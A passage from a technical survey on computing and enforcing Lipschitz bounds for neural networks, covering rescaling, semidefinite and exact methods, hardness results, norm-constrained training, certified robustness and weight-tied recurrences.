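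Kuang and colleagues lowered the product bound of an MNIST classifier by rescaling. The classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each and ten outputs. They used a standard optimiser to choose the 200 scales.

| Method | Bound | Reduction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | | |
| Best scales found | 21.94 | 18% | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 33% | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

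Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in 11% of the time. Kuang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the benefit of semidefinite methods comes from good scaling. Their evidence comes from one small network, and the share falls to 49% when measured by the factor of improvement instead of the difference. They add that the gap between rescaling and the semidefinite methods nearly vanishes in some other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser.

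Semidefinite methods with one multiplier per unit include this benefit automatically, because rescaling the units does not change the best bound they can reach. The variant with one multiplier per layer lacks this property, so it gives 50 for $W_1$ and $W_2$.

### Local bounds from ranges

If the inputs come from a known region, some units may always be active or always inactive there. A range calculation starts with an interval for each network input and computes, layer by layer, an interval $[l, u]$ for the input of every unit. A ReLU has slope 1 throughout the region if $l \ge 0$ and slope 0 if $u \le 0$. For the remaining units, we know only that the slope is between 0 and 1.

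RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) uses such slope ranges to bound the entries of the Jacobian recursively. Shi and colleagues developed a more efficient method of this type in 2022. Semidefinite methods can also use the ranges, by replacing the general limits 0 and 1 with separate limits for each unit. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies this to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid, and cites earlier work in which the narrower limits made the bounds significantly tighter. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adds local information to the layer-by-layer method, and its bounds approach the norm of the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks.

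The network of 100 alternating units shows what happens on larger regions. If its units become active at $x$ = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the slope of the whole function alternates between −1 and 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

| Region for $x$ | Undecided units | Bound from slope ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 10.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 20.5 | 20 | 11 |
| −1 to 100 | 100 | 50 |

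In the last row, the local bound rises to the global LipSDP bound. It cannot account for the fixed order in which the undecided units switch on.

In deeper networks, the intervals become too wide. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x + (-x)$ between −2 and 2, because it treats the two terms as independent. The same error occurs wherever a unit adds up values that depend on each other. In a random ReLU network of width 100 with weights of variance 2/100, the absolute weights leading into one unit add up to about 11. An interval of ±0.001 around every input can therefore grow to about ±16 after four layers, if ReLUs do not narrow it. The units' typical inputs are about 1 in size, so by then almost every ReLU's slope is undecided.

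On a small enough region around a typical point, every ReLU's slope is fixed and the local bound can be exact. Between this case and the uninformative one, it is hard to judge how tight a local bound is. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) give a test that can prove a semidefinite bound equals the true constant. Their semidefinite programs become intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

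### Exact methods

An exact method has to determine which patterns of active units can occur. Branch and bound does this by splitting the problem according to whether a unit is active. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), LipSDP gives 3, and branch and bound starts with the same upper bound while both units are undecided. It then splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, $x$ is positive, so the second unit is active too and the slope is 3 − 2 = 1. Otherwise $x$ is at most zero, both units are inactive and the slope is 0. One split therefore proves that the Lipschitz constant is 1.

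Splittgerber applies this procedure to all piecewise linear activation functions. At each step, the algorithm takes the subproblem with the highest upper bound, splits its region along the linear pieces of the first undecided unit in the earliest undecided layer, and recomputes the bounds for the new subproblems. It can stop when the highest remaining upper bound belongs to a region where every unit is decided. If it runs out of time, the highest remaining upper bound is still valid for the whole network.

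Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU with a binary variable and uses a general-purpose solver to maximise the norm of the Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis use a linear formulation, while Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024) use one with quadratic constraints.

The number of undecided units limits these methods more than the total number of units does. If a computer could check a million patterns per second, 20 undecided units would take one second, 40 would take 13 days and 60 would take over 36,000 years. Good upper bounds let the algorithm discard most patterns without checking them, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. This is why Jordan and Dimakis kept to small digit-classification networks and small regions.

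A network with few inputs is easier to bound because a program can check every linear region. With two inputs, 1,000 ReLUs in one hidden layer divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer than the $2^{1000}$ conceivable activation patterns. For $d$ inputs and $n$ units, the number of regions grows roughly as $n^d$, so checking them all is impractical for images.

### What the hardness results say after October 2026

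Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer. They do this by encoding a known hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over the corners of a cube, in the network's weights. No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact constant therefore exists unless P = NP.

Jordan and Dimakis state that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within a factor of about $N^{1-c}$ for any constant $c > 0$, where $N$ is the size of the network's description. The result applies when inputs are measured in the maximum norm or the sum of absolute values. The hypothesis is that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation",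 so the theorem as stated now depends on a false assumption.

Jordan and Dimakis's result also holds under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. Their proof converts the problem of finding a large independent set in a graph, a set of points with no connections between them, into a Lipschitz problem. David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating the independent set problem within such a factor is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* accordingly cites Jordan and Dimakis's result as an NP-hardness result.

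The same paper's result for three-layer networks is stronger because it rules out every approximation factor and also covers the Euclidean norm. An algorithm with any guaranteed factor would have to return 0 if and only if the true constant is 0, so it could decide whether a network computes a constant function, which is already NP-hard for three layers.

Other results concern networks with few inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study sums of ReLUs without biases in which every output weight is 1. These functions are convex, so they are easy to minimize, but no algorithm can compute their Lipschitz constant in time $g(d)$ times a polynomial in the network's size, for any function $g$ of the number of inputs $d$, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not show that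 they are equal.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No exact polynomial-time algorithm for two-layer networks | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No approximation within about $N^{1-c}$, in two norms | Originally the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Stands if P ≠ NP |
| No approximation within any factor for three-layer networks | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No running time of $g(d)$ times a polynomial for two-layer networks | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands; the assumption is still unproved |
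| No running time of $g(d)\,N^{o(d)}$ for two-layer networks | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |

Given the last row, an exact algorithm might have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of inputs, but nobody has found such an algorithm or ruled one out. All these results are about the hardest networks of a given type, so a particular trained network may be much easier.

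### Using the methods in a pipeline

A pipeline is often too large for one semidefinite program, and some of its stages, such as standard attention, do not satisfy the slope condition. The practical solution is to bound groups of layers jointly and multiply the bounds. Splitting a chain of twelve similar layers into four groups of three reduces the computation LipSDP needs by a factor of about $4^3 = 64$, because that computation grows with the fourth power of the depth.

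Each cut replaces a description of directions with a single number. In the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, the product bound cuts at both connections between layers and is 1.5 times the ECLipsE bound, which is a factor of about 1.22 per cut. If every cut in a 24-layer chain loosened the bound by the same factor, the product of all 24 norms would be about 100 times the joint bound. Eight groups of three layers would need only seven cuts, giving a bound about 4 times the joint bound. The factor per cut may be larger in deeper networks.

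Some of the loss is avoidable. For any invertible matrix $D$, a stage $f$ followed by a stage $g$ satisfies

$$L(g \circ f) \le L(g \circ D^{-1})\; L(D \circ f)$$

This is diagonal rescaling applied between stages, except that $D$ need not be diagonal because it doesn't have to commute with an activation function. If $f$ ends with a linear layer and $g$ begins with one, those layers can absorb $D$ and $D^{-1}$. An engineer who has only a published constant for one of the stages cannot use this method, because that constant does not determine the stage's constant after rescaling.

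Passing on a whole matrix, as ECLipsE does between layers, is better still. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extends this idea to convolutions, pooling and residual layers, so one calculation could cover both an image encoder and a small output head. Xu and Sivaranjani compared ECLipsE with LipSDP on 100-layer networks, which they had to split into sub-networks to run LipSDP. ECLipsE, which doesn't need the split, gave a better combination of accuracy and speed than LipSDP did with any sub-network size they tried.

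No choice of $D$ helps when two stages are steep at different inputs. In the earlier example with one number between the stages, $f$ has slope 10 for $x$ between 0 and 1, where $g$ has slope 0.1, so the product bound is 10 although the true constant is 1. Dividing the input region into pieces and bounding each piece separately solves this. The product of the local constants is 1 × 1 for $x$ below 0, 10 × 0.1 for $x$ between 0 and 1, and 1 × 1 for $x$ above 1. The largest product, 1, is a valid bound for all $x$, because the change in output between two inputs is the sum of the changes along the segment joining them. The method works for any continuous pipeline on a convex region, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million pieces.

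## Training networks so that the product bound is tight

The methods in the previous section apply to networks with fixed weights. A network can also be trained to keep the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants small, and in some designs this product equals the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

### Limiting each layer's spectral norm

Each training step adds an update to every weight matrix and can raise its spectral norm. A norm constraint then replaces the matrix with a similar one whose norm is within a chosen limit. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, rescales the whole matrix, so all its singular values shrink by the same factor. Capping lowers only the singular values above the limit, and orthogonalisation makes them all equal. For the earlier matrix $A$, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and a limit of 3, each method contributes a factor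 of 3 to the product, but the resulting matrices differ:

| Method | Singular values |
|---|---|
| None | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| Spectral normalisation | 3 and 1 |
| Capping | 3 and 2.24 |
| Orthogonalisation, scaled to 3 | 3 and 3 |

Computing singular values at every step is slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials. Replacing $W$ by $W - \alpha WW^\top W$ changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$ without computing any of them. A second polynomial, $\sigma + \alpha\sigma^3$, then restores the small values almost to their original size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 changes by less than 0.001%.

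A cap is only reliable if it can undo the largest possible update. The optimiser Muon keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the learning rate, so Newhouse and colleagues can calculate an $\alpha$ that keeps the weight norm within the limit. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, strictly limits the norm. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the decay strength is $\lambda$, the norm $w$ stops growing when $w = w(1 - \lambda\eta) + \eta$, which gives $w = 1/\lambda$. The more common optimiser AdamW has no such limit on its updates. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

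Reducing the product bound does not necessarily make it tighter. For example, spectral normalisation turns the matrices diag(10, 1/10) and diag(1/10, 10) into diag(1, 1/100) and diag(1/100, 1). The product bound falls from 100 to 1, but the true Lipschitz constant of the composed map falls from 1 to 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too high.

### Orthogonal layers and norm-preserving activations

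An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so misaligned directions cannot loosen the bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of keeping matrices orthogonal. The first adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, which pulls them towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second parameterises each matrix by unconstrained numbers, for example as $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$. When $\theta$ is 2 × 2, the result is a rotation by the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of $\theta$. The third changes the optimiser so that each step stays within the set of orthogonal matrices.

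ReLU would prevent this by deleting the changes that reach inactive units. To avoid this, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed activation functions in 2019 that sort their inputs. The simplest, MaxMin, puts each pair of numbers in descending order. Near almost every input it only swaps entries or leaves them in place, so it preserves the length of any small change. For example, the two-unit ReLU network for $|x|$ has a product bound of 2, twice the true constant. With MaxMin, the input weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ produce the pair $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$, sorting turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt{2}$, and the output weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ return $|x|$. Both weight vectors have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which equals the true constant.

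Layers of different widths need rectangular matrices, which can be at most semi-orthogonal. Luo and colleagues show that a semi-orthogonal matrix with fewer outputs than inputs has Lipschitz constant 1 but sends some directions to zero. With MaxMin, the bound is still exact if the layers never get wider from input to output, but it may not be if they widen and then narrow. For example, the weights $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ followed directly by $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ always output zero, although both have norm 1.

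Residual connections can also have the constant 1. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

The Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The sum rule for residual connections would give a constant of 3.

These restrictions may limit which functions the networks can represent. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1, but the proof limits the weights in the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. A 2025 result by Murari and colleagues covers residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and one output. It is still unknown which functions such networks can represent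 when they have several outputs, as in a robot controller.

### Penalising the product

Training can also add the product bound itself to the loss. Kuang and colleagues justify this with their theorem on chains of square matrices whose product is the identity. For such a chain, the bound $K$, which is the product of the matrices' norms, equals 1 if and only if every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it is a nonzero multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

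The minimum of $K$ is therefore the true constant, and training with a penalty on the bound can reach it without changing the function. For example, if $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(a, 1/a)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1/a, a)$, their product is the identity for every positive $a$. The loss depends only on the function, so it is the same for every $a$. The bound is $a^2$ for $a \geq 1$, so if $a$ starts at 10, the penalty moves it to 1 and lowers the bound from 100 to 1.

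Kuang and colleagues infer that in any network with more parameters than it needs, penalising the product makes the bound tight. The theorem proves this only for linear layers, and it can fail for ReLU. For example, the function $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but a network with one hidden ReLU layer that computes it must have slope 1 far to the right and slope −1 far to the left. Different units produce the two slopes, so the absolute products of input and output weights add up to at least 2. The product of the two weight vectors' norms is at least as large as this sum, so no penalty can bring the bound below 2, however many units the layer has.

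### The quadrature network

Kuang and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with a different activation. It replaces each number $x$ with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$, whose derivative $(-\sin x, \cos x)$ always has length 1, so no unit can become inactive and the activation preserves the length of every small change. Biases become unnecessary, because a shifted wave such as $\sin(x + b)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. In the earlier example, where biases made sine units cancel, the combined weights are zero, so the bound is also zero. Each unit also has a trainable scale $\lambda$, which turns the pair into $(\lambda\cos(x/\lambda), \lambda\sin(x/\lambda))$ and changes the function but not the bound.

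The activation alone does not make the product bound exact. For example, two units that compute $\sin x - \sin x$ have a product bound of 2, but their true Lipschitz constant is 0. The penalty has to remove such redundant weights. Kuang and colleagues minimise the loss plus $\mu K$, where $K$ is the product bound, and every 200 steps they multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of $K to the target bound.

They compared this method with four ReLU architectures that satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound for any weights. Sandwich layers are parameterized to satisfy the semidefinite condition of LipSDP, almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of each matrix, and SLL is a more flexible version of CPL. All the networks had hidden layers of 100 units and were trained on MNIST for 200 epochs. There were ten target bounds from 10 to 100, and the table gives the training loss at five of them.

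| Target bound | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | **3.1 × 10⁻⁴** | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | **3.2 × 10⁻⁵** | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | **1.7 × 10⁻⁶** |
| 59.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | **3.2 × 10⁻⁸** |
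| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | **8.4 × 10⁻⁹** |

CPL had the lowest loss at the three lowest targets, and the quadrature network had the lowest loss at the other seven. At the three highest targets, even a plain ReLU network with the penalty had a lower loss than all four certified architectures. At low targets, the ReLU network did much worse than the quadrature network, so the activation seems to matter most there.

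These differences in loss correspond to small differences in score. A loss of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ means that the score of the correct class leads by about 17.7, and a loss of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ means that it leads by about 18.6. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so MNIST is too easy to show whether the lower losses matter. Kuang and colleagues omitted the sorting activations from this comparison because they ran too slowly. They also did not measure the sensitivity of the trained networks, which is needed to calculate their tightness ratios.

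The second experiment tests the bound more strictly. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, so it must preserve the differences between images at nearly full size. If the bound were loose, a network limited to a constant of 1 would be too insensitive to do this. The quadrature network's reconstruction error on MNIST was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method, while the other constrained networks at best roughly matched it. The limit of 1 applies in a norm that each network learns during training, so the Euclidean constant may be higher.

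### How much of the allowed constant networks use

A direct way to test tightness is to train a network on a task that requires all the sensitivity the bound allows. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, trained networks to reproduce a function that jumps by 1 at $x = 0$ and has slope 1 elsewhere. No network with a finite Lipschitz constant can reproduce the jump, so the best fit has the steepest slope allowed there. They divided the largest slope of each trained network by its limit $L$ and averaged this ratio over five runs.

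| Architecture | $L = 5$ | $L = 10$ | $L = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinoshita and Toyoizumi | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Spectral normalisation | 80.1% | 68.9% | 32.5% |
| Sorting activation with spectral normalisation (LMN) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 26.0% |
| Sandwich | 84.3% | 60.2% | 16.4% |
| SLL | 77.6% | 50.0% | 15.7% |
| AOL | 65.9% | 46.5% | 15.4% |
| Orthogonal layers | 75.1% | 48.9% | 14.6% |
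| Monotone and orthogonal layers (BiLipNet) | 98.0% | 58.9% | 6.8% |

At $L = 50$, the shares for the seven existing designs correspond to tightness ratios between 3 and 15, far below those of deep unconstrained networks. But even orthogonal layers fall well short of the limit, perhaps because the test networks have only one input and one output and so must widen and then narrow.

A low share can also mean that training stopped before the network became steep enough. At $L = 50$, the ramp that replaces the jump is only about 0.02 wide, so making it steeper barely lowers the loss. A second experiment avoids this problem by fitting the line $y = 50x$, where too small a slope raises the loss across the whole input range. With spectral normalisation, the network fitted the line only when its limit was about 100, so it reached about half the slope the bound allowed.

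Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's design controls the whole network's Lipschitz constant with two numbers instead of layer by layer. Computing each output requires solving a convex optimisation problem, which makes the network slower to run. In its basic form, the network can represent only gradients of convex functions.

### Enforced bounds from small networks to transformers

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether enforced bounds work at a larger scale. They began with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. A network trained with Muon and a soft cap had a product bound of 15.2, and one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of test images correctly, even though the first network's bound was about 500 times lower. These bounds use root-mean-square norms. Because the networks have 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the bounds correspond to about 0.87 and 435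 in Euclidean norms.

They then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images. The network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger perturbations, and its confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. Dividing a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its bound without changing which perturbations fool it, so rescaling alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy under attack. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure either network's sensitivity, so their results do not show how much of the factor of 500 reflects a difference in sensitivity.

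A transformer's bound needs the two passes through the layers described earlier. In the first pass, which limits the size of each token's vector, a feed-forward block can enlarge the vector by up to the product of its two weight norms, and an attention block by up to the product of its value and output matrices' norms. In the second pass, if the Lipschitz bound before a block is $L$, the bound after its weighted residual connection is

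$$(1 - \alpha)L + \alpha L L_{\text{block}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the block's output. For a feed-forward block, $L_{\text{block}}$ is the product of its two weight norms. The paper's main text also divides this by 1.1289, although the rescaled activation already has the constant 1, so the formula as printed is slightly too low. For attention, which has no global constant, $L_{\text{block}}$ depends on the vector sizes from the first pass.

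The method trained a transformer with two million parameters on Shakespeare's text to a validation loss of 1.29, with a bound below 2. A published baseline reached 1.47, but it used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned. Newhouse and colleagues then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

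| Model | Limit per matrix | Bound | Accuracy | Largest activation | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| Hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 | 0.7 billion |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 | 0.7 billion |
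| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as much text, so some of its gain over the models with a limit of 8 may come from the extra text rather than the higher limit. None of the constrained models used layer normalisation or other common stabilising measures. Without the weight constraints, the same architecture diverged during training.

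Because the activations are so small, Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the large bounds are loose. The small activations are good evidence of this for the first pass. With a limit of 16 per matrix, a feed-forward block could enlarge a vector more than 200-fold, and this growth compounds from layer to layer. If no activation exceeds 160 on 393,000 tokens, the vectors that reach the attention blocks are probably far smaller than those assumed in the calculation, and bounds for vectors of the observed size would be much lower.

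The small activations do not show that the model's sensitivity is low. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1 in size, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Comparing the activations with the baseline's 148,480 does not show low sensitivity either, because the baseline normalises its activations before using them, so large values need not make its output sensitive. The paper does not report an observed sensitivity, which could be measured by adding small changes to the token vectors and recording how far the scores move.

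### Whether a small constant costs accuracy

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that a small Lipschitz constant does not in itself make a classifier less accurate. If a classifier's scores have constant $L$, dividing them by $L$ gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same decisions. They also trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires an extremely complicated boundary between the classes.

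They attribute the poor accuracy of many constrained networks to the loss function. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart. If the network has Lipschitz constant 1, their scores can differ by at most 1, for example 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of the correct class then can't exceed 62% for both images, even if the network classifies both correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, stays high, and training may reduce accuracy on such pairs to increase confidence on other images. Multiplying the scores by 20 before computing the loss allows probabilities above 99.99%. With a suitable multiplier, a small convolutional network with constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

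The same argument applies to the transformer results. Dividing the final scores of the model with the bound $10^{264}$ by $10^{263}$ would give a bound of 10 and, apart from rounding, leave its accuracy at 39.5%. Newhouse and colleagues chose not to do this. The rescaled model's predicted probabilities would be almost uniform, and its predictions would be no more stable than before. The 21.2% accuracy they report for a bound of 10 therefore depends on the scale of the model's scores and is not an upper limit for all models with that bound.

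What matters for a classifier is its margin, the lead of the winning score over the next one, relative to the bound. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius, the Euclidean distance within which the prediction cannot change, as

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

In one example, a standard 56-layer network classifies an image with a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 is enough to remove that margin. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

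Accuracy and robustness compete once training aims for a large radius. An image close to another class cannot have a large radius, so the network may do better overall by misclassifying it. The multiplier in the loss controls this choice. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the multiplier in the same way for networks that label every pixel. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced LipSDP, accuracy and the Lipschitz bound fell together as robust training became stricter. Stricter training affects both, so this result does not show that the lower constant caused the loss of accuracy.

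Moderate limits on the Lipschitz bound can leave accuracy intact even without rescaling. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports 97.8% accuracy on MNIST with a bound of 10.3, compared with 96.5% for an unconstrained network with a bound of 140.6. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a penalty to limit the Lipschitz constant of a network that maps images to points, and sets the target at 0.032, the smallest value that had little effect on accuracy.

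Béthune and colleagues accept that a small Lipschitz constant does limit regression. A network with constant 1 cannot fit $y = 50x$, and dividing the function by 50 to meet that bound would give the wrong answer. The scale of a robot's motor command matters in the same way. Rescaling does not help between stages either, because if one stage divides its output by 10, the next must multiply by 10 to keep the command the same.

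### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It does not change when the scores are rescaled, so it compares constrained classifiers more fairly than the bound alone. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies so far for networks with Lipschitz certificates. Its network combines orthogonal matrices with an activation that takes the absolute value of some entries, and it replaces convolutions with shifts of the image by one position. All three operations preserve the length of small changes.

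| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Certified at radius 0.14 | Certified at radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

AOL is ten percentage points less accurate than BRONet but has the higher certified accuracy at the larger radius, the trade-off Béthune and colleagues describe. The last row shows that a bigger network and more data can improve all three figures at once. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

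On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. The same architecture trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%, so the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. LiResNet, an earlier design that adds the product of its blocks' Lipschitz constants to the loss, had 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. LipNeXt has 32 blocks and a product bound of about 1, while the ordinary ResNet50 had a bound of order $10^{27}$ even before training. Brau and colleagues noted in October 2026 that no transformer has certificates at comparable radii.

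These certificates assume that the matrices are exactly orthogonal, but LipNeXt's optimiser approximates the matrix exponential during training and restores exact orthogonality only once per epoch, and the network computes in a 16-bit format. Each block multiplies by three matrices, so if every multiplication could stretch a vector by 0.1%, the Lipschitz constant of 32 blocks could be about 10% above 1, and the certified radii would be about 10% too large. In other designs, stopping power iteration before it converges causes the same kind of error. Brau and colleagues describe Tobler and colleagues' formal check of GloRo, a widely used certifier. GloRo's reference code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. Replacing the assumed norm of 1 with upper bounds on the trained matrices' norms, computed by a method such as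 Gram iteration, removes the part of the error that comes from the weights.

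## Recurrent and weight-tied stages

A weight-tied recurrence applies the same function, with the same weights, several times in a row. A recurrent network does this once for every item in a sequence. A looped transformer passes one input through the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights. Trinh and colleagues test the effect of loop depth in their robot model. If the repeated function $\phi$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the product rule gives the bound $L^K$ for $K$ repetitions:

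$$\|\phi^K(h) - \phi^K(h')\| \le L^K\,\|h - h'\|$$

Applying a stage with Lipschitz constant $L$ 12 times multiplies a deviation in its input by at most $L^{12}$, which is 0.28 if $L = 0.9$, 3.1 if $L = 1.1$ and 4,096 if $L = 2$. Luo and colleagues call a function with a constant below 1 a contraction. Each repetition of a contraction brings any two distinct states closer together.

### Spectral norm and spectral radius

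In a linear loop, $h_{k+1} = Mh_k$, the exact constant of $K$ repetitions is the norm of $M^K$. Raising the spectral norm of $M$ to the power $K$ gives a valid bound, which may be far too high. Raising the spectral radius to the power $K$ gives a number that is never too high but may be far too low. Buehlmaier illustrates the difference with the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

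Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9, but the spectral norm is 5.16.

| Repetitions | Spectral norm to the power $K$ | True norm of $M^K$ | Spectral radius to the power $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 26.6 | 9.07 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 707 | 14.6 | 0.66 |
| 12 | $3.5 \times 10^8$ | 18.8 | 0.28 |
| 50 | $4.2 \times 10^{35}$ | 1.43 | 0.005 |
| 100 | $1.7 \times 10^{71}$ | 0.015 | 0.00003 |

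After 12 repetitions, the norm bound is about 19 million times too high and the eigenvalue estimate is 67 times too low.

The eigenvalues don't show the transient growth. A change of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) after one step, then (9, 0.81) and (12.15, 0.73). Each step multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and adds five times the second coordinate. The second coordinate shrinks steadily, so the amount added shrinks toward zero. The norm of $M^K$ peaks at 19.4 after nine or ten repetitions and first falls below 1 at the 55th.

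The norm bound fails for a different reason, the misalignment that also loosens the product bound for separate layers. The first step turns the most-stretched direction into (0.985, 0.172), and $M$ stretches a change in that direction by a factor of only 1.75, but the bound uses a factor of 5.16 for every step.

$M$ is a non-normal matrix, meaning that $MM^\top$ differs from $M^\top M$. For a normal matrix, such as a symmetric matrix or a rotation, the spectral norm equals the spectral radius, and the norm of the $K$th power is exactly the $K$th power of either. In general, Gelfand's formula connects the two:

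$$\lim_{K \to \infty} \|M^K\|^{1/K} = \rho(M)$$

where $\rho(M)$ is the spectral radius. The expression on the left is the average growth factor per step. For $M$ it is 5.16 for one repetition, 1.28 for 12, 0.96 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. The spectral radius is therefore the right growth rate in the long run, but it does not indicate how many steps the long run takes. Replacing the 5 in $M$ by 500 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and raises the true norm after 12 repetitions from 19 to about 1,900.

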